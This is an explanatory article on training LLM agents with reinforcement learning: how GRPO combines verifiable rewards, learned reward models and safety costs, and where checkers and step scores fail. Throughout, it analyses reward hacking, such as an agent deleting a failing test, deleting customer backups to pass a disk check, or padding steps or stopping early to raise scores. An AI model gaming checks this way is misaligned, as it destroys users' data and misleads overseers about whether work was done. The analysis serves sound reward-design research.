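# Combining verifiable rewards, learned reward models and safety constraints when training LLM agents

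## How a reward trains an LLM agent

An LLM agent is a large language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command shell, a web browser or a programming interface (API). Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from a program that checks whether the agent completed the task (a verifiable reward), a second neural network that has learned to rate plans or responses (a reward model), or a record of broken safety rules (a safety cost). The training algorithm accepts only one number for each attempt, or one weight for each action, so a designer who wants to use all three scores must decide how to combine them. That choice determines what the agent learns when the scores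 conflict, for example when it completes a task by breaking a safety rule.

### Agents, policies and rollouts

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one. In reinforcement learning, a policy, usually written π, is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s. For a language model, the action is the next token and the situation is all the text so far. Training changes the model's parameters, θ, which changes these probabilities.

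*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than five hundred works, contrasts training agents with the older practice of training chatbots on human preferences. In the older practice, the model receives one prompt and writes one response, and the episode ends. An agent acts, receives a reply from its environment and acts again. Its actions include commands that call a tool or change something outside the conversation. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates this loop with a text game, in which the agent outputs "go south" and the game replies that the agent is now in front of a garden. The reply reveals only part of the game's state. Similarly, an agent on a server sees the directory listings it requests, not the whole disk.

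A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including every action and every reply from the environment. For example, an agent freeing disk space on a server might list the largest directories, read the list, inspect one directory, delete it, check the free space, and report that the work is finished. As *TRACE* (2026) explains, training computes its adjustments only from the tokens the model wrote, because the environment produced the tool replies.

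Researchers differ on what counts as a single action. *Agent Lightning* (2025), a framework for training agents, treats the whole output of one model call as an action, while *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats each token as an action. The two views are compatible because the probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training uses the logarithm of that probability, which is a sum over tokens.

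### Raising the probability of well-scored actions

The goal of training is a high average reward. If τ is a rollout and R(τ) its reward, the quantity to maximise is

J(θ) = E[ R(τ) ],

where E is the average over the rollouts that the current policy would produce. Nobody can list all possible rollouts of a language model, so the algorithm has to estimate from a sample how J changes with θ. An identity from calculus makes this possible: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. With it, the gradient of J becomes an average that a sample can approximate:

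∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

The sum runs over the actions in the rollout. Shen and colleagues show that the terms describing the environment drop out because the environment's behaviour does not depend on θ. The trainer therefore needs no mathematical model of how a server responds to commands. It only has to run the agent, score the rollout, and adjust the log-probability of each action in proportion to the score. This is the REINFORCE algorithm, published in 1992, and newer methods keep its core.

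In this raw form the method is noisy. If every rollout earns between 0.9 and 1.0, the update pushes the probability of every sampled action upwards, mediocre ones almost as much as good ones, and only the small differences in reward carry information. The method also handles failures poorly when rewards are 0 and 1, because a failed rollout has a coefficient of zero and the update does not directly make its actions less likely.

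Subtracting a baseline, roughly what the policy usually earns in the same situation, helps with both. The result is the advantage, which measures how much better an action or a rollout did than the baseline. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. This is because the probabilities of all possible actions always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and the baseline's contribution to the gradient averages to zero.

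### The GRPO advantage

An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), estimates the baseline with a separate network, the critic. For language models the critic has to be about as large as the policy itself, which roughly doubles the memory and computing cost. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without one. GRPO runs the same task several times and lets the rollouts serve as one another's baseline. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

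Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

If the first of four rollouts of a task succeeds and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The success then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The standard deviation here is calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by G, here 4, and taking the square root, as Shen and colleagues do. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the training objective, notes that conventions for this standard deviation differ. Dividing by G − 1 would give advantages of +1.5 and −0.5, with the same signs and order. The worked examples in the sections below divide by G.

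Because the advantage is relative, a reward of 0.6 gives a positive advantage if the group's mean is lower and a negative one if it is higher. If all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes this case for tasks that the model always solves or never solves. Multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't change the advantages, since the mean and the standard deviation grow by the same factor. Multiplying only one ingredient of a combined reward by ten can change them, because it alters the relative sizes of the gaps between rollouts.

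Dividing by the standard deviation makes advantages large in magnitude for rare successes and rare failures. When exactly one rollout in a group of G succeeds, its advantage is the square root of G − 1, which is 1.73 for a group of four and about 7.9 for a group of 64, the size used in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses a proposal to drop the division for this reason. It points out that doing so puts less weight on tasks where a few attempts succeeded and nearly all failed, and the agent may have the most to learn from those tasks.

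GRPO gives the advantage of a rollout to every token that the model wrote in it. It then maximises, averaged over rollouts and tokens,

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · KL,

where ρ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the rollout. Clipping removes the incentive to move that ratio further than ε from 1 in the direction that the advantage favours: with ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.50 and a positive advantage brings no further gain once it reaches 0.60. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) charges the policy for drifting away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning, and β sets the price. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04. Not every developer keeps the term. According to Wang and colleagues, the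 open model OLMo 3 and Mistral AI's Magistral both trained without it.

### Why several scores become one number

All of these formulas multiply the gradient of each action's log-probability by a single coefficient. A positive coefficient pushes the probability up and a negative one pushes it down. Even if an action scores well on the task check and badly on the safety record, the update can only raise its probability, lower it, or leave it unchanged.

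A trainer might try to avoid the choice by computing a separate update for each score and applying both. The algebra brings the choice back. Let A₁ and A₂ be the advantages of one action under two scores, and w₁ and w₂ the strengths of the two updates. Their sum is

w₁A₁ ∇ log π + w₂A₂ ∇ log π = (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂) ∇ log π,

which is a single update with a single coefficient. Applying both updates amounts to merging the scores, with the two strengths as weights.

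Turning several scores into one is called scalarisation. According to *GDPO* (2026), the usual practice is to add up all the reward components and apply GRPO to the total. *DVAO* (2026) describes both this method and an alternative, in which the trainer computes a separate advantage for each score and then combines the advantages. Both methods produce one advantage per rollout, but the values can differ because the first method normalises after combining and the second normalises before.

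For agents, this one number often has to cover many actions. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how training assigns credit to actions, gives the example of a wrong tool call at turn 3 that draws the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that the difficulty grows with the length of the task, and lists several methods that derive finer signals from the final outcome. Scoring each step spreads the credit more precisely, but different signals still have to be merged. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO with step scores, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its step and all later steps, so each token still gets one number.

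### Reward hacking

The training algorithm uses only the score, and its formulas have no term for what the designer meant the score to measure. Reward hacking is earning a high score in a way the designer did not intend.

Suppose a coding agent must repair a bug and earns a reward of 1 if the program passes all its tests. In one rollout, the agent deletes the failing test. The remaining tests pass, so it earns the reward even though the bug is still there. If three other rollouts in the group attempted an honest repair and failed, every action in the rollout that deleted the test gets +1.73 and every action in the honest attempts gets −0.58, as in the example above. After the update, the agent is more likely to delete the test next time. This can happen without any plan to cheat, because the deletion only has to appear once in the sample.

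The KL term offers some protection. Wang and colleagues describe the frozen reference model as an anchor against reward hacking, since the penalty becomes very large for outputs to which the reference model assigns almost no probability. This works best against degenerate text, such as nonsense strings that a reward model happens to score highly. But any capable model already assigns some probability to an ordinary command such as deleting a file, so the penalty for it may be small. Most of the protection then has to come from the scores and how the designer combines them.

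### Four attempts to free a disk

A small invented case makes the problem concrete. A server's disk is nearly full, and an agent with access to the shell must free space without deleting customer backups. Each rollout gets three scores:

- v, the verifiable reward, is 1 if a program finds enough free space at the end and 0 otherwise.
- q, the plan-quality score, is a learned model's rating of the agent's plan, from 0 to 1.
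- c, the safety cost, is 1 if the agent deleted a customer backup and 0 otherwise.

The agent attempts the task four times.

| Rollout | What the agent did | v | q | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deleted the backups and passed the disk check | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | Freed the space safely, with a mediocre plan | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | Made a good plan but ran out of steps | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | Gave up at once | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

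Rollout 1 has the highest plan rating. Deleting the largest directory is an efficient way to free disk space, and a model that rates efficiency may not account for what the directory contains. If v were the only reward, rollout 1 would also be a case of reward hacking, and deleting the backups would receive the same reward as the safe solution in rollout 2.

Training on either of the other two columns alone would work no better. Rollout 2 falls below the mean q of 0.575, so training on plan quality alone would make its actions less likely, even though it is the only rollout in which the agent did the job properly. Training on the safety cost alone would discourage rollout 1 and treat the other three equally, including the one in which the agent did nothing.

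Training should presumably favour rollout 2 most, but the order of the others is debatable. The rollout that had a good plan but ran out of steps may deserve a higher reward than the one that gave up, or it may deserve no reward, since the disk is still full. Rollout 1 freed the space but destroyed customers' data, and most operators would prefer an agent that gave up. The sizes of the gaps between rewards matter as well as the order, because GRPO uses them to set how strongly training encourages or discourages each rollout. If rollout 1's reward is only slightly below the group mean, training will barely discourage what it did.

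## Task success checked by the environment

In the disk example, a short program computed the score v by measuring the free space after the agent had stopped. Such a check takes little compute and always gives the same score for the same result, but it tests only the conditions its author wrote into it.

### How the checks work

For coding agents, the usual check is a set of unit tests, which run parts of a program and compare the output with expected values. SWE-Gym, a training collection drawn from the code-sharing site GitHub, pairs a snapshot of a software project with an issue (a written report of a bug or missing feature). Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe its reward in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* The agent reads the issue but never sees the tests. Its patch (a set of changes to the code) earns 1 if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that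 used to pass still do. Otherwise it earns 0.

Agents that change records need a different check. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to read or change a shop's or airline's database. The agent gets a reward of 1 only if the final database is identical to the expected one and the agent's messages contain every required fact, such as a refund amount. It can look things up in any order and phrase its replies as it likes. This check works only if each task has exactly one right outcome, so the team revised the simulated customer's instructions until they found no ambiguity, and ran each retail task more than 40 times to look for problems. *AndroidWorld* (2024), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, checks success using files, app databases and system settings, and uses the screen only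 where those are impractical to inspect.

A method that needs fewer resources ignores the outcome and compares the agent's tool calls with a reference list. *SpaceTools* (2025) describes a version that never executes the tools during training. This version splits a recorded run into separate exercises, one per turn, and gives the model a reward of 1 for a tool call only if the tool's name and arguments match the recording exactly. However, several sequences of calls can be equally good. *EnvFactory* (2026) notes that an agent can make two independent look-ups in either order, so the paper's reward combines a match score with a comparison of the final databases.

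Tasks with a definite answer, such as maths problems, need a program that recognises the same answer in different notations. The program converts the agent's answer into a number or formula, simplifies it and compares it with the reference answer.

### What an end-state check leaves out

Rollout 1 of the disk example passed because the check measured only free space. Comparing the whole disk with an expected state would have revealed the missing backups, but an agent can free space in many acceptable ways, so there is no single expected state. A designer can instead list the changes that must not occur. For example, the evaluator in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, rejects duplicate tickets, ineligible refunds and changes to unrelated records.

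Checking only the final state misses some faults. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 may not be sufficient for real success, because the agent might process a return without the customer confirmation that shop policy requires, and the database would look the same either way. τ-bench supports separate checks on actions and communication, but according to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), the main reward excludes them for most tasks.

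Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tried to measure how often a passing score hides such a fault. GPT-5 reviewed τ-bench conversations by three models and found violations in 27% to 78% of the successes. The criteria range from breaking a company rule to leaving a customer's question unanswered, so these percentages are not rates of serious misconduct. They also depend on GPT-5's judgement. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found milder lapses in runs with a perfect score on a successor to τ-bench. The most common was sending the user text and calling a tool in the same message. The agent's instructions forbade this, but it need not affect the database.

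### False positives and false negatives

A check can also accept a wrong result (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, gives an example of a false positive. If the task is to find the shortest walking route and the program checks only the waypoints, a driving route can pass.

A checker can be judged by its recall, the share of correct results it accepts, and its false-positive rate, the share of wrong results it accepts. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov et al., 2025), which introduced the HERO training method, measured both rates on 750 responses, with three language models each answering the same 250 hard-to-verify maths problems. The paper compared rule-based programs, a language model trained to verify answers, and a reward model called AceMath-7B-RM, which gives a continuous score that counts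 as acceptance above a chosen threshold.

| Checker | Kind | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| math_reward (verl) | Rules | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| math_verify (library) | Rules | 38.6% | 1.6% |
| math_verify (verl) | Rules | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| general-verifier | Trained language model | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 1 | Reward model | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 7 | Reward model | 62.4% | 18.1% |

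The reported accuracies imply that about half of the responses were correct, so the strictest program (from verl, a software library for reinforcement learning) rejected roughly 350 correct answers, while the reward model at its loosest threshold accepted about 170 wrong ones. Rules tend to fail on differences in presentation, such as when a response lists the elements of a reference set in a different order. Accuracy depends heavily on which rule-based program is used. The best one classified 83.7% of the responses correctly, against 75.6% for the reward model at its best threshold, and at threshold 7 the reward model did worse than that program on both rates. The problems were chosen to be difficult, many of them because their answer formats tend to cause false negatives, so recall should be higher on ordinary problems.

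In GRPO, one wrong verdict changes the advantage of every rollout in the group. Suppose two of four rollouts are correct. Accurate rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the check rejects one of the correct rollouts, that rollout's advantage falls to −0.58 and training discourages its actions. The other correct rollout's advantage rises to +1.73. A false positive makes a wrong method more likely. According to research that Zhang and colleagues summarise, systematic false negatives mainly delay learning, whereas systematic false positives can stall it or make it collapse.

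### Groups in which every rollout scores the same

Even an accurate check gives GRPO nothing to learn from when every rollout in a group passes or every one fails. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of such a uniform group of size G is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

In groups of eight rollouts, a task that the agent solves half the time almost always produces both passes and failures. At a 5% success rate, about two thirds of the groups contain no successes. Enlarging the group to 64 lowers that share to about 4% but requires eight times as many rollouts. Researchers call a reward sparse when it rarely distinguishes between rollouts.

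Zhang and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 512 SWE-Gym tasks in three runs, with eight rollouts per group. Of the 3,840 groups, 2,365 contained both passes and failures, about 21% contained only failures, and about 18% contained only passes. Tasks that the untrained model never solved made up 54% of the original pool, but the team limited them to 15% of the training set. Training on the original pool would presumably have wasted far more rollouts.

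One remedy is to drop tasks that no longer produce a mix of successes and failures. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retires tasks that its coding agent always solves or repeatedly fails. HERO instead uses reward-model scores to separate rollouts that received the same verdict.

Another remedy is to vary the reward among successful rollouts. *RETROAGENT* (Zhu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to plan the synthesis of a molecule from chemicals that are for sale. A complete route earns up to 1.0, with small deductions for long searches and deep routes. An incomplete route earns −1.0 however close it came, or −1.5 if the rollout contains no valid tool call, so most failures still earn the same reward. Under GRPO, even small deductions can have a large effect, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of rewards in the group. If four rollouts succeed and only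 one loses 0.02 for an extra search step, that rollout's advantage is −1.73, the same as if it had been the only failure among the four.

### Partial credit

Partial credit pays for progress towards a correct result and so produces differences among failures. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, designed a widely copied score for tool calls. It compares the agent's calls with reference calls and adds three quantities:

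- r_name is the number of tool names that appear in both lists, divided by the number that appear in either.
- r_param is the same ratio for parameter names, calculated for each reference call and then summed.
- r_value is the number of parameters whose values are exactly right.

The correctness score is

R = 6 · (r_name + r_param + r_value) / S − 3,

where S is the highest sum possible: 1, plus the number of reference calls, plus the number of their parameters. A perfect answer scores 3 and an answer with nothing in common with the reference scores −3. A separate reward adds 1 if the output has the required format.

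An all-or-nothing version of this design gives a reward only when every call matches exactly. Compared with that version, partial credit raised overall accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a test of tool use, from 36.7% to 46.2% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 36.0% to 44.1% for a Llama model with 3 billion. The gain was only 1.6 points for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. *Teacher-Guided Tool Learning for Small Language Models via Bidirectional KL Constraints* (2026) still used the score, with the same range, in late 2026.

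The formula is dangerous because it counts matching pieces without regard to their importance. Suppose the right step in the disk example is to call a deletion tool with two parameters, a folder (old logs) and a minimum age (30 days). The agent calls the right tool with the right age but names the backup folder. It gets 1 point for the tool name, 1 for the parameter names and 1 for the correct age, for a total of 3 out of a possible 4. This gives a correctness score of +1.5, well above the midpoint of the scale, even though the call deletes customers' backups.

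The effect of that score on training depends on the other rollouts in the group. If the other three make no tool call, each scores −3 and the destructive call gets an advantage of +1.73. All-or-nothing matching would have given all four the same reward and left the policy unchanged. If one rollout makes the correct call and two make none, the destructive call still gets +0.70. Its advantage turns negative only when most rollouts are correct. The flaw therefore does the most harm early in training and on difficult tasks, where partial credit is also most useful.

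Rewarding something that only correlates with good work can also backfire. Qian and colleagues added a reward for longer written reasoning, up to a target of 512. The smaller Qwen model wrote more, but its overall accuracy fell from 46.2% to 33.2%. *OSWorld 2.0* grants partial credit at checkpoints within each task, and its quality reviews check whether every checkpoint marks meaningful progress or only a shallow intermediate state.

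### Faulty and impossible training tasks

Coding tasks are usually added to a collection after one test run, in which the original code must fail and the reference fix must pass. This shows that at least one solution can earn the reward, but not that other correct solutions will earn it or that wrong ones won't.

Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym for both kinds of error. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, examined each condition that a fix must satisfy to pass the tests. Where either suspected an unfair condition, coding agents wrote alternative fixes that followed the issue and ran the tests on them. The team counted an error only if the tests rejected such a fix. They found that 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) had a test that rejects correct work, though models judged whether the alternative fixes were reasonable. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect conditions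 without seeing the verdicts, and in 33 cases both agreed that neither the issue nor the code settled what the test required.

Many of these tests require information that the agent never receives. In one issue, the agent has to add a warning for a certain kind of user input, but the hidden test passes only if the warning uses the original developers' exact sentence. All eight rollouts in one group added a warning. Four failed only that test, while the two that reproduced the sentence earned the reward, so GRPO reinforced the wording.

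The errors were most common in tasks that looked hardest. In the team's sample of original tasks, 74% of those that the untrained model never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A pass rate of zero is therefore weak evidence of difficulty. Some of these tasks are impossible in practice, because no agent could infer the missing requirement and the tests give no reward for reporting the problem. Fixing a task can take as little as one added sentence, which in one case raised the untrained model's result from zero successes in eight attempts to seven.

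False positives were also frequent. On the tasks that survived the audit, at least 26% of the distinct patches that passed the tests broke behaviour that had worked before. Liu and colleagues studied 21,099 candidate tasks from three other collections. Of these, 17,861 passed the usual admission test, but in 5,351 of them a plausible but wrong patch earned full reward. In another 1,233, the tests required behaviour that was not described in the issue, so the team rewrote those issues. They kept 7,500 tasks.

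Evaluation sets have similar defects, although developers usually screen them more carefully. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in the previous version. *ProbeAgent* (2026) checked 20 environments by hand and found one with a wrong expected value and five more with ambiguous output formats, such as an unstated rule about spacing. This sample is too small to estimate the defect rate precisely.

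Repairing the labels appears to improve training. Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on either original or audited tasks, matched in number and difficulty. Training on the audited tasks raised scores by 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points on two benchmarks, averaged over three runs. However, they tested only one base model, and individual scores from the two sets of runs overlapped on each benchmark. Replacing the tasks that the model never solved, a common shortcut, brought no such gain. The never-solved tasks with faulty tests had produced under 1% of the groups with mixed rewards, so removing them changed little. Tasks with faulty tests that the model sometimes solved produced about 20% of the mixed groups, and the shortcut doesn't remove those tasks.

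The evidence on false positives is less settled. Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong patches, but found no detectable change in benchmark scores. Liu and colleagues reported a gain from stricter tests, in single training runs on a larger set of tasks whose tests were known to be too loose. Benchmark scores may understate the benefit of stricter tests, because the benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches and would miss a drop in how many of these the trained agent writes.

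## Learned scores for plans and steps

A program can measure free disk space, but it's hard to write one that determines whether a plan was sensible or which of thirty commands caused a failure. Designers use trained models for these judgements. A learned score can distinguish between rollouts that a checker scores the same, and it can rate a step before anyone knows the outcome. But the score is a prediction, so training can also reward the agent for actions that the model wrongly rates highly.

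### Kinds of learned score

The standard reward model learns from preference pairs. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The reward model r reads a prompt x and a response y and outputs a number. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, converts a difference between two such numbers into a probability:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

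If y⁺ is the response that the annotators preferred and y⁻ is the other, the training loss for the pair is

L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

If the two responses score equally, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training reduces the average loss by raising the scores of the responses annotators preferred relative to the scores of the alternatives.

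The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt leaves it unchanged, and a score of 3 has no fixed meaning. GRPO removes such a constant when it subtracts the group mean. The size of the gaps still matters when the designer combines the score with other signals, so the designer has to decide how many points of r one completed task is worth.

A process reward model rates each step of a rollout. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts it with an outcome reward model, which learns from the correctness of final answers. Step labels cost more but show where a rollout went wrong. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) lists several process reward models for agents. Web-Shepherd compares each step of a web task with a checklist of subgoals. Agent-PRM learns by temporal differences, adjusting its prediction at one step towards its prediction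 at the next. SWE-PRM uses existing commercial models to rate the steps of software agents.

A designer can also give a general language model a rubric, a list of written criteria, and ask it for a grade. *ParaAgent* (2026) uses such a judge as a training reward for tool-using agents. The judge answers YES, PARTIAL or NO on quality, faithfulness and utility, and only YES counts. On 100 rollouts labelled by people, its verdicts matched theirs in 89%, 83% and 81% of cases respectively. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing the share of good rollouts, since a judge that always answered YES would agree with people often if few rollouts were bad.

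Judges of this kind rely on the text they receive and on what they learned in training. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward model that searches Wikipedia, research papers or medical literature before picking the better of two long answers to a question. To create training pairs without annotators, the team had the same language model answer each question twice, once with a source document and once without, and counted the answer written with the document as better.

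On new pairs made in the same way, OpenReward chose correctly 91.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for a reward model without tools trained on the same 27,000 pairs. On two outside benchmarks, it averaged 78.5%, barely ahead of the 78.1% for a tool-free model trained on far more data. The large lead on the first test may depend partly on how the team built the pairs. The paper tested only written answers. A similar judge for agent rollouts would have to inspect the environment, for example by checking what a deleted directory had contained.

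### What a plan-quality score measures

"Plan quality" can refer to three quantities. Plausibility is how sensible a plan sounds. The chance of success, V(s), is the probability that the agent will pass the final check from situation s. Progress is how much one step changes that probability, V(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the situation after the step.

In the disk example, listing the largest directories is a sensible command that hardly changes the chance of success. Correcting a mistake in a nearly hopeless rollout is progress, even though the chance of success stays low. Deleting the backups might raise the chance of passing the disk check from 0.2 to almost 1. A model that perfectly predicts the check's result would rate the deletion as excellent progress, because its training signal has the same gap as the check. A plausibility judge could give the deletion a low score, but only if its rubric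 or training data cover customer files.

Training also affects these quantities differently. An agent can raise the plausibility of its plan by writing more persuasively, without acting better. A predicted chance of success depends on which agent continues from that point, so predictions become outdated as the policy improves.

Some labelling schemes combine correctness and progress in one score. For *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), people labelled a step +1 if it was correct and clearly advanced the task, 0 if it was reasonable but had little effect, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. After an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an independent subtask.

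### How accurately models judge agents

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, tested whether 21 models could pick the better of two rollouts of the same task. Their benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, contains 1,171 pairs covering planning, recovery from errors, refusal of unsafe requests, and tasks for which the available tools are irrelevant or missing. Panels of language models chose the labels, and two annotators who reviewed 291 pairs agreed well with each other. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of six models in three of the seven categories, and their average over all seven.

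| Model | Kind | Hard multi-turn planning | Error recovery | Safety refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | General language model | 68.8% | 73.8% | 55.9% | 70.0% |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Reward model with a numerical score | 65.0% | 69.8% | 58.5% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5 | General language model | 45.8% | 69.4% | 84.8% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | Reward model with a numerical score | 61.4% | 75.4% | 56.9% | 66.5% |
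| RRM-32B | Reward model that writes a critique | 62.1% | 67.2% | 60.3% | 66.5% |
| Llama-3.2-8B-Instruct | General language model | 36.2% | 51.6% | 49.5% | 50.7% |

Qwen-Plus had the highest average of the 21 models, but no model led in every category. GPT-5 was the best judge of refusals but did worse than chance on the hardest planning pairs. The refusal category contains only 51 pairs, so its figures are imprecise. Accuracy fell as inputs got longer, and several models dropped below chance on inputs of more than 32,000 tokens. The pairs are deliberately easy to confuse, so these models would probably do better on ordinary pairs. Newer models may also do better.

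A judge that is right 70% of the time can still be useful for training. In a group of two rollouts, GRPO gives an advantage of +1 to the one with the higher score and −1 to the other. With this judge, the better rollout gets an average advantage of +0.4 instead of +1, so random errors slow learning but don't reverse it.

Systematic errors are more harmful than random ones because they push the policy in the same direction every time. The judges in Plan-RewardBench often preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls to one that answered directly. They gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged and for completing the original plan after the user had changed the request. In long rollouts, they also tended to overlook a safety violation that followed a series of helpful turns.

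Judging single steps is also difficult. The data set from Fan and colleagues contains 8,509 labelled steps from 1,000 rollouts. The best of 20 models, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps but identified the first error correctly in only 65.8% of rollouts. The best open model reached 68.5% and 52.0% on the same measures. Both models labelled too many steps correct and were least accurate at recognising steps that were merely harmless. A reward based on their labels would therefore often give useless steps full credit.

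*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell a correct tool call from a plausible wrong one at the same point in a task, across 984 cases. Many open language models, and process reward models built for mathematics or web browsing, struggled to exceed 55% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Training on tool use helped, but two models trained to imitate labelled examples lost 20% and 14% of their accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of task. A version trained with GRPO improved on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

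Imperfect step scores can still add information to a judgement of the final outcome. Fan and colleagues had models choose one of eight rollouts for each research question in a set. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking as the judge, choosing by predicted outcome gave 56.6% correct answers. Using step ratings to choose among the rollouts predicted to be successful raised this to 64.2%. At least one of the eight rollouts was correct for 77.4% of the questions. The percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 53, so the gain is four questions. With two other judges, it was one.

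### Adding up step scores

Suppose a process reward model scores an agent's three steps 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and the trainer uses their sum, 1.7, as the reward. The agent can increase its reward by adding a needless step, such as measuring the free space a second time. If the model scores that step 0.9, the total rises to 2.6. In a group of four rollouts that do the same useful work, if one adds this step and the other three don't, the padded rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58.

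Averaging the scores still rewards padding, since the extra step raises the average from 0.57 to 0.65, and an agent can also keep its average high by stopping early. In Fan and colleagues' human labels, the agent with the lowest success rate, a Qwen model with four billion parameters, had a relatively high share of correct steps because it tended to end difficult tasks before it could make further errors. Using only the lowest step score as the reward removes the benefit of extra steps, because that score is 0.2 with or without padding, but an agent that stops early still has fewer chances to get a low score.

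### Paying for changes in a score

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a remedy in 1999, long before LLM agents existed. Their method, potential-based shaping, rates situations instead of steps and pays only for changes in the rating. A potential Φ assigns a number to every situation, and a step from s to s′ earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ, the discount, is the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. With no discount, γ is 1.

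The scores 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 can serve as the potentials (Φ) of the situations before each of the three steps, with a potential of 0 at the end of the task. Without a discount, each step earns the change in potential, so the steps earn +0.4, +0.3 and −0.9, which add up to −0.2. A padding step between two situations rated 0.9 earns nothing and leaves the total unchanged. The intermediate potentials cancel in the sum, leaving only Φ(end) − Φ(start), which equals −0.2 for any path from the same start.

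The theorem is that adding F to the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged if Φ is bounded and depends only on the situation, and γ is below 1. The proof uses the same cancellation. From a starting situation s₀, the discounted values of F add up to −Φ(s₀), because the leftover term at step T, γᵀΦ(s_T), shrinks towards zero. Every policy's expected reward shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Without a discount, the result also holds if every rollout ends and the final potential is always 0, even when a rollout runs out of steps. If the trainer kept the potential of 0.9 in that case, the values of F would total +0.7 and the agent could gain reward by stalling at a promising point.

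In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) applied the theorem to progress ratings from a language model. They tried four potentials in a decision problem with three situations, and the best policy stayed the same each time, even with a potential whose values were 10 to 20 times larger than the ordinary reward. Wrong ratings can therefore slow learning without changing which policy is optimal. The paper does not show that the ratings speed up learning.

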